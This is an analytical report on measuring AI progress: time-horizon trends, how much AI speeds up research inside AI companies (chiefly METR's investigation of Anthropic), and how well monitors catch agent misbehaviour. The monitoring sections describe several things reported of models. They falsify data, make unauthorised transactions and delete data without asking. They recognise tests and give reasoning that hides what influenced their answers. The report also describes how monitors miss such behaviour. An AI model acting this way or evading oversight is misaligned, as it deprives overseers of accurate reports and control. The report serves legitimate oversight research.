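A separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI refitted METR's software results at 80% success and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The recent doubling time differs across the three series but is below six months in all of them.

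### How many models it takes to notice

Suppose the doubling time is either three months or six, and every new model has a 95% interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans log₂(66/5) = 3.7 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation, σ, is 0.95 doublings.

The two paces differ by 1/3 − 1/6 = 0.17 doublings per month. After two months, the faster pace would put the next model only a third of a doubling higher than the slower one would, far less than the noise in its score. More models help because they reduce the standard error of the slope:

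standard error = σ / (s × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

Here n is the number of models and s is the number of months between them. To have an 80% chance of telling the two paces apart at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be at most 0.17 / 2.8, or about 0.06. With a new leading model every two months, the standard error is 0.061 for nine models, which is slightly too high, and 0.052 for ten. Ten models would span 18 months.

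Earlier models can help by fixing the starting level. If testers knew it exactly, six new models would be enough. Narrower intervals would help too:

| Interval for each model | Models needed, starting level unknown | New models needed, starting level known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 66 hours | 10 (18 months) | 6 (12 months) |
| 6 to 24 hours | 7 (12 months) | 4 (8 months) |
| 8 to 18 hours | 5 (8 months) | 3 (6 months) |

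The calculation assumes that each model's error is independent. In practice, testers give all the models the same tasks, so some errors cancel when they compare models, and fewer models might be enough. But models from different companies don't fall neatly on one line, and this scatter means testers need more models.

The suite also has to stay hard enough throughout. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every three months, it reaches 768 hours after 18 months, or about 19 working weeks. METR's suite in early 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The horizon would pass that length in four months, when testers would have only three of the ten models they need.

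## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research inside developers

AI companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders can test them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had still not released in early November, and its staff were already using its most capable internal model in their work. A trend line based only on Anthropic's public models would have omitted all three.

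Even a test of those models would not have shown how fast Anthropic's research was going. A benchmark measures what a model does alone on an already defined task. Chan and colleagues point out that such scores can show that the automation of AI research is getting closer, but not how far away it is. A pass can also overstate how useful the work is. In its *Notes*, a collection of its rougher research, METR reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that recent agents write that passes the SWE-bench Verified tests.

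### From faster tasks to faster research

AI can speed up a single task, one person's whole job or a company's overall progress, and the three numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to coding and 60 to choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 hours, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. In general,

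speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

where f is the share of the time that AI affects and s is the speed-up of that part. With f = 0.4, the project can never go more than 1.7 times as fast, even if the coding takes no time at all. People do adapt, though. Researchers who get code almost for free may choose projects that need more code and less of everything else.

The usual company-wide measure is the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. It combines the effect of AI with that of any other causes, such as hiring more people, buying more computers or finding better data. Isolating AI's effect requires an estimate of how fast the company would be progressing today without AI, because that rate can't be observed.

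Chan and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several indicators together, since their weaknesses differ. These are the ones from their list that bear most directly on speed:

| Evidence (their metric number) | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on AI research tasks (1) | What agents could do alone | Models may have seen the tasks in training; people mostly work with AI, not instead of it |
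| Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams (2) | The effect of AI on the same tasks | The result depends on how skilled the people are and how the team divides the work |
| Compute efficiency (5) | How much less computing power a given result needs | The gain may have nothing to do with AI's help |
| Staff surveys (6) | How useful staff find AI, by task and by team | Answers are subjective |
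| Headcount and spread of performance (11) | Whether fewer people do the same work | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| Distribution of computing power (12) | How much of it goes to running AI for internal work | Companies have to classify every use |
| Capital share of research spending (13) | Whether money is moving from people to computers | Bigger training runs raise it too |

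Trials take far more work than test scores or surveys. All three can also be used to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. If AI makes the team that trains models twice as fast and the safety team only 1.2 times as fast, safety research falls behind even though both teams are faster.

### Counting code

AI generates half of Google's new code, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite. That share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If programmers accept suggestions for lines they would have typed anyway, AI could write all of the code without the company producing any more of it.

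The total amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone made Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

The disagreement is about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose researchers used to split their time equally between code and other work, and their output is the square root of the product of the two. This is a common assumption in economics, and it lets more of one input partly replace the other. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

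Suppose instead that every unit of progress needs a fixed amount of both coding and other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the other work, so research output and the amount of useful code could at most double. If the amount of code rose eightfold, at least three quarters of the new code would not help research. One commenter on Kwa's post describes a similar case, in which AI lets a team test more product ideas in code, but the team finds good ideas about as often as before.

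The eightfold rise is therefore consistent with either a large gain in research output or almost none. To distinguish between these, Anthropic would have to show what the code was for and whether the experiments run with it produced useful results.

### Asking staff

METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to be sceptical of the size of this increase.

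Surveys can overstate or understate how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues expect people to exaggerate a tool's benefits while it is new, then underestimate them once they get used to it. Staff may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does all of it, so their answers could omit the biggest gains. And AI creates new tasks, such as reading agents' logs, that a question about old tasks leaves out.

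A survey's wording and sample matter too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the number of people asked and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

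### Timing developers with and without AI

METR tested people's sense of their own speed in the spring of 2025 with a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns a treatment by chance. It recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure:

1. Each developer picked real tasks from their own to-do list and split large ones into pieces of an hour or two. This gave 246 tasks.
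2. For each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work while recording the screen, then reported the time spent and, where METR had allowed AI, how much time it had saved.

METR then compared the actual times with the estimates. Because developers made the estimates before they knew whether they could use AI, any general optimism affected both groups equally. With AI allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints, gives the results:

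| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

After doing the work, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

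The trial could not be blind, since everyone knew when they were using AI. METR checked 20 features of the set-up that might have caused the slowdown, and thought the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main reason. But the developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the tools are now long out of date. The slowdown is therefore almost no evidence of how AI affects the speed of work at an AI company in late 2026. The mistaken self-reports are more worrying, because people still answer the same kind of question about how much AI speeds them up.

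METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that recent models did seem to speed developers up materially, but that the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it.

Withholding tasks can hide much of the speed-up. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI saves 20% of the time across all ten. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI helps with, AI saves only about 7% on the remaining seven. METR therefore believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate from its raw data.

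Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 90 minutes with an agent, but a developer can supervise three agents at a time. Timing each task separately would show that it takes 50% longer with an agent, but the developer would finish three tasks in 90 minutes instead of three hours, which is twice as fast.

As one alternative, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate how much time the agent saved. METR treats the result as an upper bound, partly because people ask an agent for many things they would never have spent hours on themselves. If an agent writes a chart tool that would have taken a person five hours, but the person would otherwise have settled for a rough sketch in ten minutes, counting five hours greatly overstates the time saved.

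A company could fix part of the selection problem by randomising teams rather than tasks. It could give randomly chosen teams a new internal model a month before the others and compare what the teams achieve. A precise answer would require many teams, though, and few companies would keep their best tool from half of their researchers for long.

### Efficiency, staff and spending

Compute efficiency tracks research progress more closely than hours or lines of code do. If a developer can match last year's score with half the computing power, its efficiency has doubled. Acceleration means that efficiency multiplies faster than before. If efficiency has been tripling every year and then rises ninefold in one year, that year had two triplings instead of one, so the acceleration factor is 2, not 3.

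Chan and colleagues note that efficiency can improve even when the best achievable result doesn't. Reaching 50% on a benchmark might take less compute each year even though no model gets past 75%. Some gains also depend on scale. In one comparison they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that simply trains bigger models may therefore seem to have found better methods. Measuring efficiency can also be expensive, because it may require training extra models that the company has no other use for.

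Headcount is easy to report, and outsiders can estimate it from public sources such as LinkedIn, but it is also easy to misread. A company that automates its research might employ fewer researchers. But until automation is complete, AI can make each remaining researcher more valuable, so the company may hire more. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking how widely performance varies among researchers, since AI may help some much more than others. Performance is hard to measure fairly, though, because research often looks unproductive for a long time before it produces results.

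The capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing:

capital share = computing costs / (computing costs + staff costs)

If a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on researchers, computing's share of the total is 60%. If it spends $1.35 billion and $450 million the next year, the share rises to 75%. The increase could mean that agents are doing work that people used to do, or only that the company trained a larger model. A breakdown of the company's computing use can show which, because it separates training runs from running models for staff.

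According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Running its own models surely costs OpenAI less. Rapid growth in such spending is a good early sign that staff are relying on AI more, but not that they are getting more done.

### How much work AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research by automation level. At level AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of work that Claude leads at under 1% in February and 26% in August.

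Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. That makes it practical to rate a large amount of work, but the models might overrate their own contributions, and an upgraded model might rate the same work differently. Anthropic could check for the first problem by having staff rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and for the second by having the August model rate February's work again.

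Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure speed. If people used to do that work and now spend no time on it, they can spend all their time on the other 74%, and the whole goes 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes time, which lowers this figure, and some of the work may be extra experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. But the 26% also leaves out all the help Claude gives on work that people lead, and counting that help would raise the figure.

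Measurements from two dates are also a weak basis for forecasting. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August passes 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes it in October 2026. Neither curve shows whether the last part of the work is much harder to automate than the first.

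### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. Its September 2026 post covered January to July, and its November update added detail, revised the method and extended the series. In that update, the October success rates were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks without help. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour of repairs, so it would help if OpenAI also published how much human time each success took.

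Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about AI's usefulness in research. He compares the 80% horizons, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, with extrapolations from METR's tests, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for failures that were not the agent's fault, such as ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools.

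Much of that gap may come from whose speed is used to measure tasks. A company may have in mind how long its own experts would need, and on METR's own code such insiders were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. Naam accepts that the difference could be up to tenfold and correctly replies that his gaps are larger. But if the two companies did measure tasks by their own researchers' speed, dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of only 3.3 and 4.1, which is six or seven months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

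The gap also looks smaller at a lower success rate. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The one-week tasks in METR's November update, taken as 40 hours, are 18 times that long, compared with Naam's factor of 33 at 80% success. Insiders' greater speed could just about account for all of the smaller gap. The comparison is rough because it relies on two broad groups of tasks and METR's estimated task times, but it suggests that real work reduces agents' reliability more than it limits the length of task they can sometimes complete.

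Even if Naam is right about reliability, an unreliable agent can speed up research. Suppose that describing a six-hour task to an agent and checking its answer takes a researcher half an hour, and that the agent succeeds 35% of the time. If it fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. Trying the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than about 8% of the time.

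The example assumes that the researcher can recognise a wrong answer within that half-hour. If wrong answers go unnoticed, later work may rely on them, and the apparent time saving could become a loss. As long as the researcher catches them, short horizons on real tasks are compatible with a substantial speed-up of the whole company.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on a whole company comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi lists what METR could examine:

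- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them;
- past improvements in the efficiency of training and of running models;
- training compute by area, headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- surveys of how much each team thought AI helped;
- the amount of code merged and the company's spending on AI agents over time;
- internal documents on research that models had done autonomously;
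- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive to publish, so readers can follow the main calculation but not the full argument.

That calculation uses the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

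Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It makes sense for this range to be wider than the confidence interval around the two slopes, which doesn't account for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

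METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its extra contribution makes Anthropic's research 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9 times. The acceleration is the 0.9 above the old rate, so without that contribution Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times the old rate, and 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6. With the ends of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.1. These figures leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, since that is part of the old rate.

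Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

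Both sets of numbers could be right. If AI makes one part of the research process 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, that part only needs to have taken 41% of the original time for the whole process to go 1.6 times as fast. The remaining time could be spent waiting for training runs or making decisions that depend on their results. But someone who mistook a 19% slowdown for a speed-up could also be badly wrong about a 12-fold speed-up, so the numbers being compatible doesn't show that they are right.

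Naam reports a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This only partly conflicts with METR's conclusion, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in other inputs that money buys, such as staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR saw headcount figures, but it says it may have underrated causes other than AI, and it thinks such causes played a large role in late 2025.

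Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can grow by copying methods that others have already found, but only until it takes the lead. METR also cautions that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

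Figures from outside Anthropic offer some support for this doubt. Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal capability index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's public index has since late 2024, although the indexes differ and the periods overlap. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it has more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, since he thinks coding agents matter more for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The emphasis on coding and agent tasks also makes Anthropic's index less suitable as a measure of general progress.

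METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. According to the German version of its summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, there are signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Progress could speed up further if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in the current one.

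So far, AI mostly assists researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. If it does, people would no longer have to take part in every step, so the limits on speed may change too.

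The evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is good, but the evidence for the size of the speed-up is weak.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has published lower figures than METR's. thezvi reports that the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and this estimate rose to METR's 1.9 once the data included newer, unreleased models. An estimate of at least 1.5 is consistent with 1.9, and all three figures fall within METR's confidence interval.

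The differences matter more for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and METR's report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. According to KSL, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

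Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Dated index scores for the unreleased models would be especially useful in that analysis, because outsiders could then recalculate the two slopes and see how much the 1.9 depends on choosing October 2025 as the dividing line, without learning how Anthropic trained the models.

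## Measuring whether monitoring catches misbehaviour

As agents do more of the research inside AI companies, they take far more actions than people could ever read. Companies therefore use monitors, usually other AI models that read an agent's actions or written reasoning and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. Four numbers describe how well a monitor works:

- coverage, the share of agents' activity that the monitor checks at all;
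- detection rate, the share of bad actions in that activity that it flags;
- false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags;
- time to discovery, the time between a bad action and the moment when someone who can respond learns of it.

A monitor can only flag misbehaviour in the traffic it checks. In October 2026, METR looked at OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. It estimated that monitoring could cover 75% to 94% of their traffic, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. With that coverage, a monitor that detects 90% of bad actions in the traffic it checks would flag 68% to 85% of all bad actions. The share would be lower if agents misbehave more often in unchecked traffic.

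A detection rate also needs a unit, such as per action or per incident. If a monitor flags each bad action only 10% of the time, but an agent needs 20 such actions to do any damage, the monitor has an 88% chance of flagging at least one, assuming the chances are independent. They usually aren't, because a monitor that misreads an agent's purpose once may misread it every time. Companies should therefore publish both rates.

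### Nine real alarms in a thousand

Suppose that one action in 100,000 is bad, and that a monitor flags 90% of bad actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag nine of the ten bad ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A perfect detection rate would add only one catch. A lower false alarm rate changes the workload much more:

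| False alarm rate | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,668 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 3 hours |

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% throughout, but in practice a monitor that raises fewer false alarms also misses more misbehaviour. A company can avoid this trade-off by having a second monitor check the alarms before a person does. If the second monitor keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 2% of the false ones, about 9 real and 20 false alarms remain. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Two copies of the same model with similar instructions may well flag the same harmless actions.

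Companies can also sort alarms by severity. OpenAI's monitor grades behaviour from 0 to 4, and grade 3 means that a reasonable user would strongly object, for example because the agent deleted cloud data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of internal coding work, the monitor gave grade 1 or 2 to 13.6% of the model's tasks and grade 3 or above to 0.06%. A million tasks would produce 136,000 minor flags and about 630 serious ones. People could read 630 flags, but if they read only those, the relevant detection rate is the share of serious misbehaviour that the monitor grades 3 or above.

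### Planting test cases

Real traffic is a poor source of data on detection. At one bad action in 100,000, a tester would have to read 30 million actions to find 300 bad ones, because the actions that the monitor missed carry no label. Testers therefore plant bad actions themselves and count how many the monitor flags. This is the third metric on Chan and colleagues' list, which they call oversight red-teaming:

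1. Build an isolated copy of the company's research environment, with the same oversight systems that it uses in production.
2. Instruct or fine-tune a model to misbehave in specified ways, such as sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation result.
3. Record every attempt and every alarm.
4. Divide the number of attempts that the oversight systems caught by the number of all attempts, overall and for each type of task.

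Small tests prove little. If a monitor's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough cases that a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs the monitor to catch all of 299 cases of misbehaviour. With one miss, the same claim requires 473 cases, and with two misses, 628. Even a good monitor will often fail the 299-case test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching every case, so a tester who expects to make the claim should plan for many more cases.

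The test cases also have to be varied. Testing 300 versions of one trick reveals very little about how well the monitor catches other tricks. If a tester spreads 300 cases evenly over six kinds of sabotage and the monitor catches them all, the overall miss rate is below 1%, but the miss rate for any one kind could still be almost 6%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases, and nobody knows which mix a real misbehaving agent would choose.

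Shared collections of cases would make monitors easier to compare. In October 2025, METR published one called MALT, which contains natural and prompted examples of behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test how reliably monitors detect such behaviour.

Chan and colleagues class the result of a planted test as a measure of oversight capacity, because it comes from a controlled experiment. The oversight a company achieves can be much lower. For example, if a monitor catches 95% of planted cases, but the company runs it on only 80% of its traffic and staff open only 60% of the alarms in time to act, the company stops about 46% of bad actions (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6).

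The copy of the research environment has to be isolated to prevent real harm, which may make it less like the original and change how the model behaves. A model that follows an instruction to misbehave may also leave different traces from one that misbehaves for its own reasons. Testers could compare the two by running the monitor on transcripts of misbehaviour that nobody asked for, though there are far fewer of those.

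### How often models misbehave

A detection rate doesn't show how much misbehaviour there is to detect. Chan and colleagues' fourth metric addresses this with misalignment evaluations, which test how often and how well a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. More misbehaviour means more demand for oversight. Many companies already run such tests, so the metric takes little extra work, but the test settings are usually shorter and simpler than real research. Developers may also train on the tests, deliberately or by accident, and models may behave better if they recognise that they are being tested.

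Sarah Schwettmann's group at Transluce, a research organisation that builds oversight tools, trains AI agents to search for situations in which a model fails. The agents can find very rare failures, but Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025) that this doesn't show how likely those situations are in the real world. To learn that, testers need real user data or realistic simulated users.

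OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra is a good attempt to fill the gap. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last step, had Astra write a new last step, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. The monitor then graded what Astra did. Astra received 34 flags of grade 3 or above, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks.

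A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this test from the model's chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra were 47% of its rate for Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

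That would be a steep fall, and other results suggest that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI counted bad outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, in simulated workplaces and found a rate of 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

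OpenAI reserves grade 4, the most serious, for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has given that grade only by mistake or in synthetic tests, so the only evidence that it would recognise such a plan comes from those tests. The simulation produced no grade 4 flags for either model. Even if the monitor were perfect, no flags in 54,218 tasks would show only that the rate is probably below one in 18,000. A company whose agents do a million tasks a week could still have 55 cases a week.

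### Scoring monitorability

Planted tests measure a company's whole oversight system. Monitorability is narrower: it describes how well someone could detect a model's misbehaviour from what the model leaves behind, such as its chain of thought. OpenAI measures it with a suite of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test the model does a task, and then a monitor answers a question about what the model did. There are three kinds:

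- In an intervention test, the tester adds something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solution paths, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to name the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model tried to cheat on a coding task.

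*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a study of how training changes these results, gives the formula for the usual score, which goes by the name g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it,

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the detection rate, and the true negative rate is 1 minus the false alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, since its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25.

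The score gives equal weight to both rates. This suits a test where about half the cases are positive, but not a company where only one action in 100,000 is positive. The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms, scores 0.899. A monitor with 95% detection and 5% false alarms scores slightly higher, at 0.903, but raises 50,000 false alarms per million actions instead of 1,000. The score is useful for tracking how revealing a model's reasoning is, but a company shouldn't use it to choose a monitor.

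In intervention tests, a model may ignore the hint. Its reasoning then contains nothing for the monitor to find, so a low score would be unfair. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* leaves out cases where the hint changed the output in fewer than 5% of instances, and OpenAI doesn't report a result if fewer than 10% of instances show a detectable effect.

This filter can create its own bias. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same tests to a model called Beam, describes taking 30 responses to each question with the intervention and 30 without. If half the answers go each way, the difference between two such groups varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Some hints will therefore seem to work when they don't. Choosing questions by that difference and then scoring the monitor on the same responses would exaggerate the effects. The Beam report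 avoids this by filtering on one set of responses and scoring on another.

Scores from different papers often can't be compared, even when the metrics have similar names. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a study of 12 models, reports the geometric mean of the two rates for its outcome tests. This is the square root of g-mean², so a g-mean² of 0.72 would be reported as 0.85. For its process test, it reports only the detection rate.

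*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score, which allows for successes that would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model gets a question right in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with it. At least 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the successes, are due to the hint. A monitor that attributes 60% of the successful runs to the hint therefore gets 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. But the score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that credited the hint every time would get a perfect score, but 0 on g-mean².

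The monitor also affects the score. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor for both Sol and Astra, so the comparison between them is fair. If the company switches to a stronger monitor for its next model, it will have to rescore the older models with it, or better monitoring will look like more revealing reasoning.

Outsiders can run these tests only if they can see the model's full chain of thought. The Beam report uses GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because that model exposes it. For models that don't, the public relies on test results from the developer or from evaluators with special access.

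### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI scored Astra with three monitors: one given only the chain of thought, one given only actions and final outputs, and one given everything.

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

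Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those that saw only actions. The rise in the action-only score therefore doesn't make up for the decline in what the chain of thought reveals, particularly since OpenAI found that part of that rise came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In one environment, two cases that the monitor missed accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI publishes a result for an outcome test if the test has at least three positive cases. With only three, a single miss lowers the detection rate from 100% to 67%.

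Most of the fall in the chain-of-thought score came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. When the two models' reasoning was the same length, their scores were much closer, although Astra still did worse in some environments. In one group of health questions, for example, outside opinions shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave a different, plausible justification.

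Comparing the models at equal reasoning length helps explain why monitorability fell. But a company that wants to know what a monitor will catch in use should compare them at the same effort setting, because users choose the setting rather than the length of the reasoning. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. The test suite has over 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because a model with that much control might also be able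 to hide its intentions.

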